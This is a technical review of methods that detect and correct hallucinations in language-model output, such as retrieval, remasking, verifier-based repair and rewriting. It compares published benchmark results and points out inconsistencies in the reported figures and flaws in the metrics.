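In the 2023 experiments with FLARE, a single search lowered text-davinci-003's score from 72.9 to 68.6 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?" Two versions that searched at fixed intervals also lowered it, to 71.2 and 71.0. A passage about pears may well describe orchards and varieties without saying whether the fruit floats.

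*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) defines a measure for this kind of harm, the parametric override rate:

$$\text{POR} = \frac{\text{right without passages and wrong with them}}{\text{right without passages}}.$$

On StrategyQA, the single search must have turned at least 5.9% of the right answers wrong (4.3 of every 72.9). The rate was higher if the search also corrected some wrong answers. But the test had at most 500 questions, so the net loss was at most 21 answers, and some of it may be due to chance.

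*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses the same ratio for systems that search repeatedly. One cause it identifies is an irrelevant passage early in a chain of searches, which can lead the model to abandon a correct first hypothesis.

Passages that state a wrong answer do more damage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families on passages with a wrong name planted in them. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. With the correct passage, the same models scored 53.3% to 72.8%. Small models know few facts, so they would have missed some of these questions even without a passage. Misleading passages therefore override real knowledge less easily than the 4.3% suggests.

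An accurate passage can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a text about the television series *In the Heat of the Night* that correctly named NBC as the original broadcaster. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that reran it much later, and changed NBC to MeTV. The page was about the right programme but the wrong period, much as the passage about Beau Biden is about the right university and family but the wrong man.

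### Edits that spread, and edits that stop too soon

An editor that rewrites the whole passage can change unflagged sentences. For example, the only error in a passage about the Indian pay commission was the year of the report. Thorne and Vlachos's T5 editor cut the passage to one sentence. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that also searches and revises, replaced it with a chatty remark about minimum pay. RARR changed only the year, from 2016 to 2015.

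A diffusion model avoids this problem because it cannot change anything outside the mask. But that text may depend on the claim the model replaced. Suppose a later sentence in the Biden draft read "He often returned to Philadelphia to visit his old university". After the system replaces "Pennsylvania" with "Delaware", that sentence no longer makes sense.

RARR introduced an inconsistency when it edited an answer to the question of whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. The original answer was that he has five fingers on each hand, so one hand is enough. RARR found evidence that he has four and changed the number but kept the conclusion, so the answer was still wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest a further round of editing for logical coherence.

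A larger edit is less likely to leave contradictions behind, but it puts more correct text at risk.

### When feedback adds errors

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, studied models that describe images, sound and video. The description plays the role of the draft and the image the role of the evidence. A common way to correct a description is to have the model criticise it and then revise it:

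$$F_t = \Phi(X, Y_t), \qquad Y_{t+1} = \Phi(X, Y_t, F_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model, *X* the image, $Y_t$ the current description and $F_t$ the criticism. The model receives its own description along with the image, so a false claim in that description can influence how it interprets the image.

In one example, a photograph shows a wakeboarder on the water but no boat. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat when asked for a description, but that it led to an unseen source when asked to list separate facts. Zhao and colleagues repeated this comparison with nine pairs of things that often occur together, such as water and boats or kitchens and knives. Listing facts reduced mentions of the absent object by a factor of about 2.6.

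They then tested several kinds of feedback on 1,000 photographs from COCO, which have human captions, and averaged the results over three runs. BERTScore measures how close a description is in meaning to those captions.

| Feedback | Descriptions that name an absent object | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Model reads image and description together | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Model reads them separately | 7.0% | 0.603 |
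| Separately, and a program ranks the claims | 5.0% | 0.643 |

Reading the two together made the descriptions worse on both measures. The fall in BERTScore is about twenty times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The rise in absent objects is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 0.8 points, so it is much weaker evidence.

Volcano, a published method, also has the model read the image and description together. In the same study, it reduced the share of named objects that were not in the image from 6.9% to 4.2%, while the share of descriptions naming at least one such object stayed at 7.0%. Reading the two together therefore does not always amplify hallucinations, and the details of the prompts seem to matter.

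The method in the last row of the table is TIGER. It extracts short facts from the image once and from the description in every round. A program then gives each claim *f* in the description a risk score:

$$r(f) = \big(1 - s(f)\big) + \lambda\, c(f),$$

where *s* is the support for the claim among the facts from the image, *c* is the strongest conflict with any of them, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in this test. If the image shows two trucks, the claim that there are three scores high on conflict. In each round, TIGER passes the riskiest fifth of the claims to the model for revision. Its feedback mentioned an absent object in 2.0% of a separate set of 1,000 images, compared with 5.0% for joint reading.

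Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what repeated correction can achieve. If $R^{(0)}$ is the total risk at the start, the expected risk after *T* rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{(T)}\big] \le (1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta + \xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}.$$

In each round, the system repairs a share $\alpha$ of the claims and removes a share $\varepsilon$ of their risk. The edits add at most $\beta$ of new risk elsewhere, and mistakes in extracting the claims add at most $\xi$. The original risk shrinks with every round, but the allowance for new risk does not. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so each round removes a tenth of the risk, and that $\beta + \xi = 0.05$. The guaranteed upper bound on risk then never falls below 0.5, however many rounds are run, because at that level each round can add as much risk as it removes.

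### RARR's checks and scores

RARR's agreement test, which determines whether to edit at all, mainly protects the original text. When Gao and colleagues removed it, preservation fell by 6.5 to 8.3 points on all three datasets. Attribution fell on two of them but rose slightly, from 44.6% to 46.3%, on the reasoning passages from StrategyQA.

RARR's limit on the size of an edit can block good changes as well as bad ones. To correct the credits of the song "It's My Party", an editor had to replace one songwriter with four and make two smaller changes. This takes more than 60 character edits in a passage of about 220 characters, which exceeds a limit of 50 characters but is within a limit of half the passage's length.

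Small false edits pass easily. The first two sentences about *In the Heat of the Night* have 152 characters, and changing "NBC" to "MeTV" takes four edits. If the human raters judge that the edit keeps the original intent, which counts as 1, the preservation score is

$$1 \times \left(1 - \frac{4}{152}\right) \approx 0.97.$$

If raters accepted the MeTV page as support for the new sentence, the attribution score would also rise. The edit would then score well on both scales even though it replaced a true claim with a false one.

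The scales are more useful for showing how much an editor sacrifices to agree with its evidence. Gao and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Here are the results for passages written by PaLM and LaMDA:

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before → after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (PaLM) | T5 | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
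| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA (PaLM) | T5 | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC conversations (LaMDA) | T5 | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

T5 is the best editor on all three datasets if attribution is the only measure. On StrategyQA, it raised attribution by 27 points but kept almost nothing of the original passages. RARR's gains are smaller, between 7 and 15 points, and well over half of the sentences still lack full support after its edits.

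The two goals, supporting the text with evidence and preserving the original wording, conflict less than these results suggest. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and preserved 88% of the text. The harmonic mean of their support and preservation scores was 93.6.

The combined score can also penalise a good correction. One passage said that California produces the most peaches. When RARR searched with that sentence, it found an article supporting the claim and left the text unchanged. When it searched with a neutral question, it found a newer article that named South Carolina, and edited the text. The edited version scored lower because the edit reduced preservation and the outdated claim already had a source.

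### Deleting, substituting or rewriting

A stricter system can check each new sentence against the evidence before accepting it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) built such a system and compared three ways to repair the same answers.

A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers in RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked unsupported words. The annotators had found hallucinations in 740 of the flagged answers and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with hallucinations, so the system never repaired them.

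The repair then works as follows:

1. A program splits the flagged answers into 7,926 separate claims.
2. A verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, reads each claim with the whole source and answers whether the source supports it. Its score is $P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$.
3. Claims that score at least 0.5 stay. The other 3,014 go to repair.
4. The system deletes the claim, substitutes the most similar piece of source text, or has a smaller Qwen model rewrite it.
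5. A final check rejects new text that contains a number, date or name missing from the source. The verifier also scores the edited text again.

If the check rejects a rewrite, the system tries substitution, and if that also fails, it deletes the claim. The check on names and numbers would catch an invented graduation year for Biden. It would not catch "Pennsylvania" if the source also described Beau's education, so the verifier would have to catch that error.

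The source for the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" supported the possible 15-year term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while substitution and rewriting removed only the date.

| | Delete | Substitute | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted rewrites | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Accepted pieces of source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
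| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The rewriting system deleted more claims than it rewrote. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites for the 3,014 claims, and the final check rejected 773 of those rewrites, or 46%. Even with substitution as a fallback, 54% of the claims sent for repair were deleted. A strict acceptance check therefore turns many attempted corrections into deletions, and someone who saw only the final text could not tell which deletions began as attempted corrections.

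Three language models then judged whether each whole answer still contained a hallucination. These are the shares of the 916 answers in which they found one:

| Judge | Before repair | Delete | Substitute | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion ranks first and rewriting last under all three judges, though for Llama the difference between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance. The size of the effect varies widely by judge. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma.

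The high rates after repair reflect the judges' tendency to flag clean answers as much as errors in the answers. Before any repair, Qwen found hallucinations in 74.4% of the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean, Llama in 78.4% and Gemma in 97.7%. The ranking is therefore better supported than any of the percentages.

### Why deletion looks better than it is

As with FAVA, a score based on the share of supported claims rewards deletion as well as correction. The score can even improve when the system deletes true claims, as long as it deletes a larger proportion of the false ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues provide the numbers to show this, because they compared the verifier's decisions with the annotators' marks. They could match 6,921 of the claims to exact positions in the answers:

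| | Claims with a marked hallucination | Other claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 1,206 | 5,715 |
| Sent for repair | 1,035 (86%) | 1,549 (27%) |
| Left alone | 171 | 4,166 |

If the system deletes every claim it sends for repair, the share of claims with a hallucination falls from 17.4% to 3.9%. But the annotators had marked no error in 1,549 of the deleted claims, so a reader would lose three sound claims for every two unsupported ones. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the annotators may have overlooked errors in some of the 1,549.

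The system also changed 83.5% of the clean answers it received. An edited clean answer lost an average of 2.69 claims with deletion and 1.28 with rewriting. The detector at the start left another 1,581 clean answers alone, so the system edited about 8% of all clean answers in the test set. Running the verifier on every answer without that filter would have put many more sound claims at risk.

The verifier would have done better with a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.5. It would have sent 451 fewer sound claims for repair, though it would also have missed 83 more unsupported ones. The best cut-off may also depend on the task. The verifier sent for repair 49.6% of the claims in answers to questions but only 34.3% of those in summaries, because its confidence scores were much lower for claims in answers.

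Claims kept is an imperfect measure too. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its confusing menu. The new sentence came straight from the source and counted as a claim kept, although it had nothing to do with the original claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, so their results cannot show which repair readers would prefer.

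### When one verifier selects the repairs and grades them

If the same verifier had graded the answers after deletion, it would have found no unsupported claims, because every remaining claim had already scored at least 0.5. However, the annotators had marked hallucinations in 171 of those claims. The verifier would also have counted the deletion of 1,549 other claims as correct, since it had rejected all of them.

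Mulakkayala and colleagues reduced this problem by having the judges read whole answers and by adding two judges from other model families. But their main judge was still Qwen2.5-32B, which had also been the verifier. Its ratings showed the largest improvement for all three repairs, as one would expect if it shared the verifier's mistakes. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the judges also differed in other ways. Gemma, for example, flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer, so its ratings could show little improvement.

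Repeated attempts make the problem worse. The verifier accepted 171 of the 1,206 claims with a marked hallucination, or 14.2%. If it accepted false rewrites at the same rate, and each attempt were independent, a system that produced three false rewrites in a row would get at least one accepted with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.142)^3 \approx 0.37.$$

A loop that keeps rewriting until the verifier agrees therefore selects for errors that the verifier cannot see.

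*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measured the damage from a mistaken verifier in a system that answers questions using European heart-care guidelines. An audit of 160 cases included 59 real hallucinations. The system corrected 38 of them, narrowed 8 to weaker claims and did new harm in 4. In another 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewrite turned it into an error. Mistaken rejections therefore did more damage than faulty rewrites of real hallucinations.

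The audit also found 11 claims that were medically defensible but unsupported by the supplied guidelines. The system typically weakened these claims until the verifier stopped flagging them, which left the text safe but less informative.

Correction still removed far more errors than it added. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. In the final answers, 49 of the claims that the verifier still rejected were genuine errors, and corrections had introduced 17 of these (35%). By the system's own count, 96.2% to 98.8% of the final answers contained no flagged claims, but this count misses any true statement that the system rewrote into a false one and the verifier then accepted.

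## How much hallucination is removed, and by which step

A corrected text can contain fewer errors because the system found the doubtful words, the model had a second try at them, or the model had evidence to work from. Separating these effects requires experiments that remove one part at a time. Shah and colleagues ran two such experiments on OSCAR, which compares eight drafts from a diffusion model and refills the spans where the drafts differ.

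### OSCAR with and without evidence

The first experiment varies the retrieval. The scores are LLaDA's average F1 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

| Method | F1 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 51.7 | – |
| Ordinary retrieval, no remasking | 53.5 | 1.8 |
| Remasking, no retrieval | 60.8 | 9.1 |
| Remasking, search with the full question | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| Remasking, search with each flagged span | 64.2 | 12.5 |

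In this experiment, most of the improvement comes from remasking without any search, which accounts for 9.1 of the 12.5 points. Evidence adds another 1.6 to 3.4 points, and only 1.8 when the model answers once with retrieved text in its input.

Weak retrieval may be part of the reason. OSCAR keeps one passage per search, but HotpotQA questions need two facts. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the results of one search for each question. This raised the share of right answers on HotpotQA from 28.6% to 41.0%, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%. With a better search, evidence might have contributed more to OSCAR's results too.

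LLaDA's HotpotQA score before correction is also surprisingly high. Its exact match was 37.0 without retrieval, whereas Llama 3.1 8B reached only 28.6% under a more lenient rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. Kim and Ye measured 15.7 for LLaDA itself. Different prompts and question samples could explain some of the gap. LLaDA's input may also have included the paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with its questions, which would mean the runs "without retrieval" had evidence.

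### What flagging and refilling contribute

The second experiment adds CommonsenseQA and changes how OSCAR chooses and corrects the text:

| Method | Average F1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 62.9 | – |
| Keep the draft that agrees best with the others | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| Refill random spans | 62.8 | −0.1 |
| Take the most common token at each position | 65.1 | +2.2 |
| Flag spans, then correct them in an untargeted way | 65.4 | +2.5 |
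| Full OSCAR | 69.0 | +6.1 |

The 6.1-point gain here is the same improvement as the 9.1-point gain in the first experiment. It looks smaller because the average now includes CommonsenseQA, where OSCAR never changes an answer. This gain therefore also came without retrieval.

Refilling spans helps only when it targets the right words, since refilling random spans brings no benefit. Majority voting gains 2.2 points, over a third of the total gain, by comparing the drafts without refilling anything.

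The other 3.9 points are harder to explain, since the refill would have to find right answers that most drafts had missed, without new information. Part of the difference may come from a weakness in the voting. If one draft has an extra word near the start, voting position by position can produce a garbled sentence, whereas a refill is more likely to be coherent. Shah and colleagues do not define "untargeted" correction, so the row for it does not settle what caused the difference.

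Chance is not a plausible explanation, since OSCAR fixed many more answers than it broke on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

### Inconsistent figures in the OSCAR paper

The paper's headline is an F1 gain of 8.3 points across LLaDA and Dream. Its own results for each dataset give a lower figure:

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 10.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
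| Dream | 10.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

The average gain over both models is about 6.0 points, or 9.05 without CommonsenseQA. The paper also reports a gain of 6.1 points for LLaDA alone, so Dream would have to gain 10.5 points for the combined average to be 8.3.

The reported gain in factual precision is also inconsistent. At the standard setting of eight drafts and eight refill steps, FactScore rose by 0.072 in one table and by 0.148 in another. The second table also shows a gain of only 0.048 with sixteen drafts, although Shah and colleagues say the benefit of more drafts levels off after eight. The number of RAGTruth answers is 500 in the description of the experiment and 1,788 in the results.

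These inconsistencies don't show that OSCAR fails, and the F1 scores for single datasets are consistent throughout the paper. But no independent replication seems to have been published, so the inconsistencies remain unresolved.

### The cut in hallucinated spans

The RAGTruth results are the most direct measure of hallucination in the OSCAR paper:

| Task | Answers with a hallucination | Gain in FactScore | Cut in hallucinated text |
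| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | 18.4% | 0.052 | 38.4% |
| Summarising news | 24.2% | 0.073 | 41.2% |
| Describing businesses | 66.8% | 0.092 | 43.7% |

OSCAR cut hallucination on RAGTruth by 41.1% on average. Its top fifth of positions contained 67.3% of the hallucinated ones, so it must have repaired about 61% of the hallucinated text that it flagged. On TriviaQA, it corrected only 28% of the wrong answers that could be detected from its drafts. RAGTruth's tasks come with source documents, which may partly explain the difference. If those documents were still in the prompt during the refill, the model could copy the right detail from them.

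The counting method may be another reason. RAGTruth's human labels cannot cover words that the model writes during correction, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they judged those words. If they counted a hallucinated span as removed whenever its wording changed, replacing "Pennsylvania" with another wrong university would count as a success.

Annotators also often mark a whole phrase when only part of it is false, as Rykov and colleagues note. If the label covers "the University of Pennsylvania" and only "Pennsylvania" is wrong, changing that word removes the whole error but only a quarter of the marked words. The percentage of marked text removed can therefore overstate or understate how many false claims were removed.

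### Independent tests of a second try

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent evidence on remasking without retrieval. It tests three methods that remask low-confidence words while a diffusion model is still generating text. The strongest, WINO, gives the model an extra masked copy of each position so that it can predict the word there without seeing it. If the word's probability is below a threshold, WINO masks it again. Saber remasks the words whose confidence has dropped the most, and COVER keeps, remasks or replaces words using an estimate similar to WINO's.

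Earlier tests mostly compared WINO and COVER with a slow baseline that writes a fixed number of tokens per step. Frković and colleagues instead compared them with Fast-dLLM, which writes every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold and never revises it. They ran LLaDA and Dream on two maths and two programming tests, tried several thresholds, and compared the best accuracy each method reached.

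With the usual 32-token blocks, each completed before the model starts the next, WINO raised average accuracy by only about 0.4 points for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. Saber and COVER changed it by at most about 1.3 points. With 128-token blocks, WINO gained 1.3 and 1.5 points, but this only recovered accuracy lost to the longer blocks, and WINO still scored below Fast-dLLM with short blocks.

More exact flagging did not raise accuracy in the programming test where Frković and colleagues tried it. They masked one word at a time to compute the exact confidence that WINO estimates, which took about 14 times as many model runs. The difficulty came after flagging, when the model put the same token back in 75% to 95% of the remasked positions.

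When the researchers also masked the neighbouring tokens, or those written at about the same time, the old token came back at least as often. This weakens the idea that surrounding text leads the model to repeat its mistake, but doesn't rule it out, because more distant text could still have favoured the old token and many of the remasked tokens may have been right in the first place.

Remasking helped more when randomness had introduced mistakes. WINO raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.6 points when the model sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one, and it added 3.2 points to a method that decides at random which positions to fill. OSCAR also writes its drafts in random order, so they may contain more accidental mistakes that a second try can fix.

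Tests on maths and code are a poor guide to results on facts about the world, but Yao's test on TriviaQA also showed almost no gain. None of these tests showed a gain comparable to OSCAR's large gain without evidence.

### FLARE's gains depend on evidence

The results differ for FLARE, which works left to right, and runs a search and rewrites a sentence when it contains an unlikely word. These are the main results from Jiang and colleagues (2023). The last row measures factual consistency, and the others show exact match.

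| Task | No retrieval | One search | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with a hint | 40.1 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp summaries | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

A single search provides about half of FLARE's gain over no retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, and more than four fifths on ASQA and WikiAsp, where the answers are longer. Jiang and colleagues did not test rewriting without new passages, so their results cannot show how much rewriting contributes by itself.

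Moskvoretskii and colleagues reran FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Questions | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | FLARE's searches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 1.4 |
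| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 4.1 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

FLARE beat a single search on only two of the six sets, and on two of five when SARDI's developers re-ran it. 2WikiMultihopQA is the only set where FLARE did better in all three studies, so the original paper's best-known result comes from the set most favourable to FLARE.

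A simpler method did better on every set except 2WikiMultihopQA. It measures the model's uncertainty about its whole answer and searches once if that uncertainty is high. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the best of 27 uncertainty measures for each set, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. Still, knowing which sentence was doubtful seems to have helped little on most of these questions.

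### Long answers

A long answer offers more chances to fix errors and to damage correct text. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) tested correction on such answers in *FactCorrector*, using different amounts of evidence. Their system splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and passes the doubtful claims and the relevant passages to a model that rewrites the answer. They compared it with two simpler prompts, one with no evidence and one with passages found for the question as a whole.

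Their measure is the relative gain in factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

$$G = \frac{2\,(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})}{P_{\text{after}} + P_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise from 0.50 to 0.74, for example, gives a gain of about 0.39. Averaged over the four models in the study, the gains were:

| Evidence | Biographies | History answers | Everyday explanations |
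| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| Passages for the question | 0.39 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Passages for each claim (FactCorrector) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

On biographies, nearly all of the improvement depended on the evidence, and without it two of the four models made the text worse. The everyday explanations improved almost as much without evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen similar questions and answers in training. A second try can work when the model has already learned the right answer. This may also explain why OSCAR gained more on trivia than on HotpotQA.

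The history answers were already about 89% supported or better, so there was little room for improvement. FactCorrector's small gain there comes partly from its design, because it keeps a new version only if its assessor gives it higher precision, and the same assessor produces the final scores. The two simpler prompts have no such filter, so comparing them with each other is fairer.

Flagging mattered most for text that needed no correction. The researchers gave three of the models 100 true claims and had another model judge whether the output kept each claim's meaning. The models changed the meaning of 70% to 83% of the claims when the prompt had no flags or evidence, and 13% to 40% when they used FactCorrector.

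In a small study of 30 explanations, human judges found that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the right ones. The average explanation had 2.3 wrong claims, of which it fixed about 1.6, and 4.4 right claims, of which it failed to preserve 1.2.

The audit of answers about heart-care guidelines used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* concludes that correction reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, but its starting count of 284 hallucinations includes only those the verifier had flagged.

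To estimate what the verifier missed, a doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. The result implies that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or some 452 of 14,274. Suppose that correction left these errors alone:

| | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged errors | 284 | 49 |
| Missed errors (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 736 | 501 |

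On this estimate, correction removed about a third of the errors. The doctor's sample was small, so the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 963, and the reduction anywhere from 19% to 62%. The audit also reports that only 1.7% of final answers were still wrong, but that figure excludes errors the verifier accepted.

Better evidence improved flagging as well as rewriting. When the researchers restricted the search to the relevant section of the right guideline, the verifier flagged 47 of 59 distinct hallucinations over three runs, compared with 42 when it searched all the guidelines. A single run flagged at most 41% of them.

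### Commercial models with search

No published test seems to measure how well span correction works in the strongest current models with web search. The nearest is a test of links by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They gave three models a tool that checks whether a web address works and whether the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has ever stored the page. The models could replace bad links over several rounds. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of links that did not work changed as follows:

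| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.1 is probably too low, because Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of the model's final links had never existed, and those should be a subset of the links that do not work. The tool could not classify about a fifth of GPT-5.1's and Claude's links.

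Even so, the improvement is much larger than in most tests of factual correction. A request to a web server shows fairly definitely whether a link works, while a passage about Joe Biden's family can be misread. But the study did not check whether the linked pages support the claims beside them, which a working link does not show.

The models also had to act on the tool's results. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, even though this evidence left little room for interpretation, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of checking.

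### What the scores can hide

Exact match can rise without any hallucination disappearing. If a refill changes "University of Delaware, in Newark" to "University of Delaware", the score goes from 0 to 1 although both answers are right. The score can also miss false statements. For 2WikiMultihopQA, Jiang and colleagues scored only the final answer extracted from FLARE's reasoning, so an invented date earlier in the text would not lower the score. The more lenient rule of Moskvoretskii and colleagues does not penalize extra words, but it would accept "Delaware or Pennsylvania".

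An F1 gain of 0.5 on one question may come from replacing a false name or from trimming a wordy answer. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers by meaning when they tested OSCAR's detector, but they do not report the accuracy scores it gave them before and after correction, which would show how much of the gain came from better facts.

Factual precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of relevant facts from retrieved sources that the answer includes. On one set of long answers, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. Measuring recall would show when a system has gained precision only by deleting claims.

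Precision also depends on the evidence given to the checker. In the same study, only 13.3% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's biographies had support in the retrieved evidence, while Mishra and colleagues reported 66.7% for biographies by ChatGPT. Both used Wikipedia. The models differ, but Jafari and colleagues found that most failed claims were unsupported and few contradicted the evidence. Much of the gap may therefore come from how much text the checker was given. Gains in factual precision are hard to compare across papers for the same reason.

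Language models that act as judges make mistakes of their own. In the heart-care audit, GPT-5.4 reviewed 906 decisions by the verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, and agreed with 74.2% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa$ was 0.505, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Only 45% to 51% of the verifier's flags were real hallucinations, so a study that took every flag as an error would have counted about twice as many as there were. Judges were even less reliable in the comparison of deletion, substitution and rewriting, where they flagged most of the clean answers.

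### Running costs

The costs are not directly comparable, since each study measured something different:

| System | Compared with | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSCAR | one ordinary LLaDA run | 1.3 times the time, 1.67 times the memory |
| WINO | Fast-dLLM | up to 1.3 times the time with blocks of 32, 1.7 times with 128 |
| FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B | one model call and one search | 2.1 to 5.1 calls and 1.4 to 4.1 searches |
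| FactCorrector | one rewrite | a model call for every pair of claim and passage |
| Heart-care checker | – | about 1.65 cents per run |

OSCAR's peak memory rises from 19.2 to 32.1 gigabytes. Its time rises by only 30% because the graphics processors work on all eight drafts at once. Eight drafts still take about eight times as much computation as one, so the delay would probably be longer on a server already busy with other users. Drafting and refilling account for all the reported extra time, which leaves none for the searches.

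The number of model calls FactCorrector makes grows quickly with the length of the answer. An answer with 7 claims and 20 different passages needs about 140 calls per round to compare each claim with each passage. The heart-care checker is cheap because a small model does most of the reading, about 33,000 tokens per run. Running it three times would cost about five cents per question. Three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the known hallucinations, roughly twice as many as one run.
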